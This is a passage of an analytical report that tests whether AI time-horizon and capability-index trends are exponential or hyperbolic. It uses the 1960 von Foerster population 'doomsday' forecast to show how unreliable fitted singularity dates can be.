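An exponential and a hyperbola that both fit the past data differ most at the longest time horizons, which METR can't measure well. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long. METR had already described the task set as "nearly saturated" in its *February 2026 progress report*. In a June post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it said its own figures were not robust.

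Estimates of somewhat shorter horizons are also sensitive to the data. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because the model did unusually well on a few of them. Better performance can also lower the estimate. If the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, with its other results unchanged, the estimate would fall from 11 hours 59 minutes to about nine hours, because the fitted curve would be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length.

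Errors in estimated task lengths can look like acceleration. People have been timed completing only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. In any noisy set of estimates, the largest are likely to be too large. This inflates the horizons of the best models but barely changes those of weaker models. METR's tentative correction lowers the leading horizons by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. If Opus 4.5's horizon were 30% shorter, the last doubling time in the table above would be 144 days instead of 113.

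Kwa and colleagues found a related distortion in SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems with estimated times. Horizons on it doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. METR's contractors attempted four problems estimated to take less than 15 minutes, and three took longer, one of them 84 minutes. If the time estimates for easy problems are too low, weak models get horizons that are too short, and later progress looks too fast.

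### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, so Epoch estimates the benchmarks' difficulty and the models' ability together, much as an exam board can compare students who sat different exams.

Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, reports that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. A later analysis, with data up to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. The leading model scored about 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), a rise of about 16 points a year. So this series also sped up once and then rose fairly steadily.

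Points and doublings are different units, but they may be closely related. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared METR's horizons with an aggregate capability score of a similar kind. In a fit to 14 recent models, the score explained almost 98% of the variation. Donahue predicted a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos before METR had measured it, and METR later measured at least 16 hours.

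If each point multiplies the horizon by the same factor, a steady rise in the index means a constant doubling time. At 14 points and three doublings a year, each doubling corresponds to about 4.7 points. The index therefore supports the reading that the pace changed once, but it isn't fully independent evidence because both series cover many of the same models.

### Rival curves through the same horizons

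Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential to their data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, to METR's measurements. The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compares four more shapes.

| Curve | Data | Reported fit |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential (Kwa and colleagues) | 12 leading models, 2019–2025 | R² of at least 0.96, on a log scale |
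| One sigmoid (Ge and colleagues) | 15 leading models, 2019 to November 2025 | mean squared error 27.37, against 339.93 for METR's exponential |
| Product of two sigmoids (Ge and colleagues) | the same 15 models | mean squared error 203.69 |
| Linear, quadratic, power-law and saturating ability (*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*) | the newer task set, up to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 | Brier score 0.067 for all four |

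Kwa and colleagues also tried a hyperbola, which fitted poorly. The poor fit can't rule out every hyperbola, because one with a feedback exponent z just above zero is almost indistinguishable from an exponential. They avoided curves with more parameters, including the double exponential, because 12 AI models were too few to justify them.

The sigmoid's much smaller error is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ge and colleagues measured errors in the horizons themselves, whereas METR's exponential minimises errors in their logarithms. On Ge and colleagues' measure, missing a 173-minute horizon by 10% counts about 27 times as much as overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon a hundredfold. The fit therefore depends almost entirely on the latest models. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present their curves as a plausible alternative, not as proof of a plateau.

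Their single sigmoid has since proved wrong. It grows fastest on 6 June 2025, the point at which a sigmoid reaches half its final height. Leading time horizons were then around 100 minutes on the task set they used, so the ceiling must be near 200 minutes. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and even METR's lower figure of seven hours is far above that ceiling.

The product of two sigmoids is harder to dismiss. One sigmoid represents the base model's abilities and the other represents reasoning, which companies began to train explicitly in 2024. The first passed its point of fastest growth in November 2024, and the second was due to pass it in June 2026. Because the two are multiplied, a new technology can sustain growth as an old one levels off, and the product can look exponential for years. It flattens if no further breakthrough comes. This model stays close to METR's exponential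 until July 2026, so the two can be told apart only at time horizons that METR can't measure reliably.

The third comparison treats each task like an exam question with its own difficulty. Two tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. A task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times longer. All four curves have the same Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted probabilities and actual results. Yet their forecasts differ widely, and the saturating curve almost never reaches a horizon of one month. None of the four has a pole, so the post doesn't test a hyperbola, but its results suggest that these data could reveal little about one.

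### The superexponential option in AI forecasts

The AI Futures forecasts allow horizons to grow superexponentially in the future. The "Doubling Difficulty Growth Factor" parameter sets how difficult each doubling is compared with the previous one. METR (2026) accepts that horizons will eventually grow superexponentially if AI matches people at every task, but objects that there is little data on this parameter. Changing the parameter can move the predicted arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050.

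As a simplified calculation, suppose automated coding requires a horizon of 125 working years, a threshold that *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* mentions in connection with these forecasts. That is about 14 doublings above 16 hours. Even if the first doubling takes four months, the forecast is very sensitive to how long the others take.

| Each doubling takes | Time to 125 working years | Pole |
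|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 2.6 years | after 3.3 years |
| the same time | 4.7 years | none |
| 10% more time than the last | 9.3 years | none |

In the first case, the second doubling would take 12 days less than the first. METR's measurements are far too imprecise to detect this difference.

### A curve chosen for its pole

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek essay from early 2026, fits hyperbolas to five series: scores on a knowledge test called MMLU, the amount of AI output a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code that AI writes, and the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. Each curve has the form k/(T − t) + c, where T is the date when it reaches infinity. The essay rejects exponentials because they never reach infinity at a finite date, so its method assumes a singularity in advance.

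For four of the five measures, moving the pole further into the future never makes the fit worse, because a hyperbola with a very distant pole is practically a straight line. Only the paper count has a best-fit date, a Tuesday in 2034, as the author acknowledges. Correcting three wrong MMLU scores that a reader had pointed out did not change the date. The essay concludes that human excitement is heading for a singularity while machines improve steadily.

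Even the paper count isn't good evidence of hyperbolic growth, because the test compares the hyperbola only with a straight line. A hyperbola fitted to ordinary exponential growth would also give a finite date. For example, a quantity that doubles every year might have values of 1, 2 and 4 in years 0, 1 and 2. The hyperbola 12/(4 − t) − 2 passes through all three points and has a pole in year 4. In year 3 it predicts 10, but the quantity reaches only 8.

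The essay also takes the logarithm of AI output per dollar before fitting, so a straight line means exponential growth rather than improvement by equal amounts.

### What would go to infinity?

Whether a series can have a pole depends on its unit. A test score can't have one because it can't exceed 100%, but the odds of a correct answer can. If a score starts at 50% and rises by ten percentage points a year, the odds start at 1, rise to 1.5, 2.3, 4 and 9 over the next four years, and become infinite in year 5. They follow the hyperbola 10/(5 − t) − 1 exactly, where t is the time in years, even though the score rises at a constant rate.

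An index without a maximum can be rescaled in a similar way. If the Epoch index keeps rising by 14 points a year from 167, the quantity 1/(237 − index) becomes infinite after five years, but nothing special would happen to AI when the index passed 237. Growth in an input doesn't show whether capability is approaching a singularity either. Genewein and colleagues point out that if computing power grows exponentially, capability could grow linearly, exponentially or somewhere in between, depending on how much computing power each further gain requires.

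Time horizons are measured in hours, but hours of task length aren't amounts of capability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extrapolates METR's trend to AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030", which counts every doubling of the horizon as a doubling of capability. With the β of 0.86 used earlier, doubling the horizon raises the success rate on a task as long as the old horizon from 50% to about 64%. METR adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can automate. Horizons also depend on the kind of task, and those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

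Kwa and colleagues think that horizons could become infinite. If an AI has at least a 50% chance of completing any task that human experts can, no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 50%, so its 50% horizon is infinite. The trend in horizons would then have a pole on the date such an AI was released. They stress that this doesn't mean the AI could do every possible task.

For example, suppose a model completes 90% of one-hour tasks, and its success rate drops by 20 percentage points each time tasks get ten times longer. Its 50% horizon is then 100 hours. If better training reduces that drop by five points each year, the horizon changes as follows.

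| Year | Fall per tenfold increase in length | Success on 100-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 points | 50% | 100 hours |
| 2 | 10 points | 70% | 10,000 hours |
| 3 | 5 points | 80% | 100 million hours |
| 4 | none | 90% | infinite |

In year 3 the horizon is about 50,000 working years, and no person could do a task that long to check it. According to METR, even a three-year horizon has no clear meaning yet, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects that last months involve working with others. In year 4 the 50% horizon is infinite, but the model still fails one in ten of the one-hour tasks, so its 95% horizon is less than an hour.

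## Can a fitted curve tell us the date of a singularity?

Most predicted singularity dates are still in the future, but the best-known one has passed. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that the human population would approach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026 if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. On that day, there were about 8.3 billion people. The curve had fitted the earlier data well and stayed close to the real population for about three decades after publication, but that wasn't enough to make the date reliable.

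### The 1960 forecast

Biologists often assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his co-authors, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, supposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate. A larger population would then cope better with nature and grow faster. They let growth per head rise with a power of the population N:

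dN/dt = a0 × N^(1+1/k)

This is the general growth equation from earlier, with a feedback exponent of z = 1/k. Its solution is

N = K/τ^k

where τ is the number of years left until the pole. They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found the values that fitted best: k = 0.990 ± 0.009, K = 1.79 × 10^11 and a pole at 2026.87 ± 5.50 years. So z was about 1.01, almost exactly its value in the pairwise model of invention. The estimates typically lay about 7% from the curve.

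The margin of five and a half years is too wide to identify a particular day, though the decimal .87 does fall in mid-November. The 13th was von Foerster's birthday, and choosing it was probably a joke. He and his co-authors also ran the formula backwards and found a lone "Adam" about 200 billion years ago, roughly eight times the age they quoted for the universe.

According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the forecast "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd" in letters to the journal Science, and the three forecasters defended it vigorously. One objection, reported in Head Topics' *인공지능 종말론과 교차하는 1960년 인구 특이점 연구*, a Korean news summary, was that pregnancy takes nine months. This rules out the last part of the curve, because from the spring of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than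 nine months, which is impossible even if every woman on Earth is pregnant.

Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما أخطأ العلماء في موعد نهاية العالم* (2026) reports a different complaint from the epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse, who says von Foerster chose an equation that was bound to produce a doomsday. He is right that any fit would have produced a date, because the formula has a pole for every positive k. But when k is very large, the curve is almost exponential and the pole is extremely distant. The population data could have produced such a fit but didn't.

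### Thirty good years

The next table compares the fitted formula with the actual population. The actual figures come from Head Topics, Bellina and colleagues, and Pielke's essay *Doomsday Friday* (2026).

| Year | Fitted curve, billions | Actual population, billions |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | over 5 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |
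| Start of 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

In the 1960s and 1970s, the curve did better than conventional demographic projections, which kept underestimating growth. SciTechDaily says the population began falling behind the curve in about 1993. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, says it was still ahead in 1994. The disagreement hardly matters, because the two lines crossed at about that time.

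The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than the total population did. On the curve, the rate is 0.99/τ, which rises from 1.6% a year in 1963 to 2.7% in 1990 and 14% in 2020. The actual rate peaked at about 2.3% in 1963, according to IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*, and then fell. By the early 2020s it was about 1%. The total stayed near the curve for another thirty years only because the population had been growing faster than the formula required and had risen above the curve.

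Two years after the original paper, the public health expert Harold Dorn wrote in Science that the forecast would set a record for how quickly events proved it unreliable. Anyone who judged the forecast by total population would have thought Dorn wrong until the 1990s, but the growth rate proved him right within a few years. The growth rate is the thing to check because a hyperbola requires it to keep rising.

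### Why growth slowed

Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* quotes the demographer Dalkhat Ediev, who thinks that falling mortality, especially among children, drove most of the acceleration of population growth in recent centuries. Such a fall can happen only once. Suppose 40 babies are born each year per thousand people, and yearly deaths fall from 35 per thousand to 10. Population growth then rises from 0.5% to 3% a year. At that birth rate, growth can never exceed 4%, even if nobody dies, but growth on the 1960 curve exceeds 4% from 2002 onwards.

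Birth rates also fell, and the global rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by halving the birth rate, for example by taxing large families. Ediev points out that people turned out to have this mechanism built in, since surveys almost everywhere find that they want about two children. Some governments did use coercion, including China with its one-child policy, but the economic demographer Dean Spears thinks birth rates would have fallen without it (Popular Science, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026). If he is right, the forecast would have failed even if nobody had heeded its warning.

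In the same article, the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says of von Foerster, "He got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right."

The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the forecast in Science in October 2026. He thought the mathematics was sound but that the forecast mistakenly treated a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his example of an observer in 200 BCE who extrapolated the growth of the Neolithic period and so would have expected today's population by the year 1000. Birchenall applies the same caution to forecasts about technology and AI, where rapid progress may be real and important without accelerating forever.

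He also calculates a doomsday of his own, 5 May 3108, when the planet would be empty if the world's population shrank by 0.77% a year, as Japan's now does. (A steady decline at that rate would leave about two million people on that date, so his calculation must include some other assumption.) He means the date as a warning to people who now extrapolate falling birth rates in the same way.

Ediev is more generous to the original model. He thinks its fit may reflect a real feedback, in which more people produce more knowledge, which helps more people survive. That seems plausible. If he is right, the model's failure shows that the date at which a curve goes to infinity can be worthless as a forecast even when the curve fits centuries of data and reflects a real mechanism.

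### How much growth does it take to see a hyperbola?

The hyperbola 10,000/(100 − t) from the start of this report has its pole in year 100. Suppose an observer knows its starting value exactly but measures the latest value with an error of 7%, the typical deviation in the 1960 data. The table shows how much the quantity has grown by the latest measurement, how far an exponential through the true first and last values lies above the hyperbola halfway between them, and the pole dates the observer would calculate.

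| Observed until year | Growth so far | Exponential divided by hyperbola at the midpoint | Pole if the latest value is 7% too high | Pole if it is 7% too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1-fold | 1.001 | year 63 | year 310 |
| 50 | 2-fold | 1.06 | year 94 | year 108 |
| 90 | 10-fold | 1.7 | year 99.3 | year 100.8 |
| 97 | 33-fold | 3.0 | year 99.8 | year 100.2 |

After half the time to the pole, a quantity growing hyperbolically has only doubled. Midway through that period, the hyperbola is about 6% below an exponential with the same start and end values, and errors of 7% could easily hide the difference. After 90% of the time to the pole, the quantity has grown tenfold, and the two curves differ by a factor of 1.7 midway through the period, which is hard to miss.

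Von Foerster and colleagues had data like the last row's. Their data covered about 97% of the time from year 0 to the pole, and their curve rises 28-fold over that period. They had good grounds to reject an exponential. Scaled up to 2,027 years, the last row's range of pole dates is about nine years wide, close to the 11 years spanned by their own margin of error. Their margin was therefore reasonable for errors in the data, but it didn't allow for a change in the growth law.

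They also calculated how precisely earlier rulers could have predicted the date using the same formula and the population figures of their own time. The margin would have been 300 years for Charlemagne, 110 for Elizabeth I and 30 for Napoleon. They claimed a margin of about 10 years for their own prediction. (Bellina and colleagues misread these figures as the time each ruler would have expected to wait for the pole.) Each margin is roughly an eighth to a quarter of the time then remaining. As in the table, the predicted date gets more precise as the pole approaches, but only as long as the population stays on the curve.

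### The same data, different dates

When researchers refit a hyperbola with newer data or other methods, the pole often moves by much more than its stated error. In 2001, Johansen and Sornette used population and economic data and estimated 2052 ± 10 years. Bellina and colleagues used population data from the years 1000 to 2020 and estimated 2084 ± 0.6 years. These ranges don't overlap with each other or with the original one.

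That last error is so small because it measures only how well the data determine one slope. Bellina and colleagues forced their curve to pass exactly through the 2020 population. The resulting curve gives about 4 billion people for 1960, when there were 3 billion, and growth of about 120 million a year after 2020, when the actual figure was about 75 million. A curve that overestimates current growth by 60% is a poor basis for predicting a date 64 years later, though they describe this as agreement.

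Fits to world economic output give equally unstable dates. An earlier hyperbolic fit to GDP per person had its pole in 2005. Bellina and colleagues consider its closeness to the 2008 financial crisis a coincidence. Their own fit to total GDP has its pole in 2048, with an error of 0.4 years.

### Lists of milestones

Some researchers fit hyperbolas to the pace of major events in the history of the universe and of life. One list, which goes back to Kurzweil and the physicist Theodore Modis, has the 27 milestones mentioned earlier, from the first stars to the internet. Another, by Alexander Panov, has 20, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc. The rate of events is one divided by the wait until the next. Fits that Bellina and colleagues take from earlier work, including a reanalysis by Andrey Korotayev, are

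rate = 2.054/(2029 − t) for the Kurzweil–Modis list

rate = 1.886/(2027 − t) for Panov's list

where t is the calendar year. In both, each wait is about half the time left until the pole.

Two lists give nearly the same date, close to von Foerster's, but their agreement may be weak evidence for that date because compilers probably list recent events more densely than old ones, which they know less about and find less important. Suppose that major events happen at a constant rate, and that the chance of a compiler including one is inversely proportional to its age. The listed events then follow a hyperbola exactly, with a pole at the moment the compiler writes the list, so a list made in 1900 would have put the singularity around 1900.

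The entries suggest that these lists favor recent events. The Kurzweil–Modis list combines the first complex cells, sex, photosynthesis, atmospheric oxygen and plate tectonics into a single milestone. Each could be counted separately, and the list would then show more activity two billion years ago. Panov's list gives the end of the Cold War the same rank as the origin of life, though a biologist writing ten million years from now might well leave out the Cold War.

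Technology surely changes faster now than stone tools did half a million years ago. But measuring that acceleration requires a rule for what counts as a milestone, fixed before looking at the dates, and neither list has one.

The date of the pole also depends almost entirely on the last few entries, since an error of a few decades is negligible on a scale of billions of years. Bellina and colleagues refitted both lists and got 2058 ± 18 years for the Kurzweil and Modis list and 2016 ± 3 years for Panov's, though 2016 had already passed when they published.

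In their method, the pole comes at

t0 + w/β

where t0 is the date of the second-to-last event, w is the wait from then until the last event, and β is the feedback strength they fitted to the whole list. For Kurzweil and Modis, this is 1970 + 45/0.513, or about 2058. If the last milestone had come in 1995 instead of 2015, the wait would be 25 years and, with the same β, the pole would be in 2019. Moving one event by 20 years moves the singularity by 39.

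There is some reason to doubt these particular dates. Bellina and colleagues count the ages on the list back from 2020, which puts the milestone that includes the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970. The transistor was invented in 1947, and the structure of DNA was discovered in 1953. The ages make more sense if the original compilers counted from 2000. In that case, every event happened 20 years earlier and the pole moves from 2058 to 2038, which is a larger shift than the stated margin of error.

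### What do physical limits add?

The most obvious limits on hyperbolic growth may take effect very late. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our descendants would "be squeezed to death". Using their figure of 52.7 million square miles for the Earth's land area, the curve implies about 3,900 people per square mile at the start of 2026, which is crowded but far from fatal. The curve doesn't reach one person per square yard until about nine hours before the pole. The real population stopped following the curve more than thirty years earlier, for reasons unrelated to space.

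Computing has an absolute limit too. In quantum mechanics, a system with energy E can switch between fully distinguishable states at most 4E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant. If a kilogram of matter could use all its mass-energy, about 9 × 10^16 joules, for computing, it could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nagy and colleagues mention this kind of limit, and work on it, as one possible reason for computing trends to break.

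A one-kilogram computer that performs 10^14 operations a second is 122 doublings below the quantum limit. If the speed of such computers keeps doubling every two years, engineers would reach the limit in about 244 years. If the doubling time instead starts at two years and shrinks by 0.05 years each year, the pole is 40 years away, and engineers would reach the limit only 33 days before it.

Landauer's limit on the energy needed to erase a bit is much closer for conventional machines. Nordhaus's desktop figures leave room for at most a 2.6-billion-fold improvement, or about 31 doublings. If the computer's power supply is fixed, its speed can rise only as fast as its energy per operation falls. Exponential growth would then reach the limit in 63 years, and the hyperbola would reach it in 32 years, eight years before the pole.

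Rising costs could end it even sooner. Nagy and colleagues cite the investor Steve Jurvetson, who observed in 2004 that the price of a chip factory was doubling every three years. At that rate, a factory would cost about a thousand times as much after thirty years. Few companies could afford one unless chip sales grew almost as fast.

Physical limits therefore set only the latest date by which the trend must end, and the population case suggests that it can end much earlier.

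### What would a pole mean?

Koppl and colleagues, whom Bellina and colleagues quote, interpret a pole as the point where the model no longer applies. This is the most modest interpretation and is hard to dispute. Nagy and colleagues go further and take hyperbolic growth as a warning that a change of regime will come before the pole. Their example is population growth, which had already clearly slowed when they wrote in 2011.

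Bellina and colleagues object that these equations contain no resource limits or other outside constraints, so the pole date has practically nothing to do with when growth will slow. The population data support them on timing, since the growth rate began to fall in 1963, more than sixty years before the pole. Nagy and colleagues' claim still holds, but only because "before the pole" covers any date from now until then. Their claim also requires that the trend is hyperbolic, which the worked example shows is hard to establish until late.

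Some writers on "Big History", which treats the history of the universe, life and humanity as one story, expect a transformation around the pole, which they call Threshold 9. Panov has speculated about the civilisations that might follow. The curve gives a date but no other support for this expectation. Population followed the same equation with almost the same pole, and its main change was a shift towards smaller families that began decades before the pole. A forecaster who argues that AI or any other technology will transform the world around 2027 or 2045 needs evidence about what that technology can do and what limits it.
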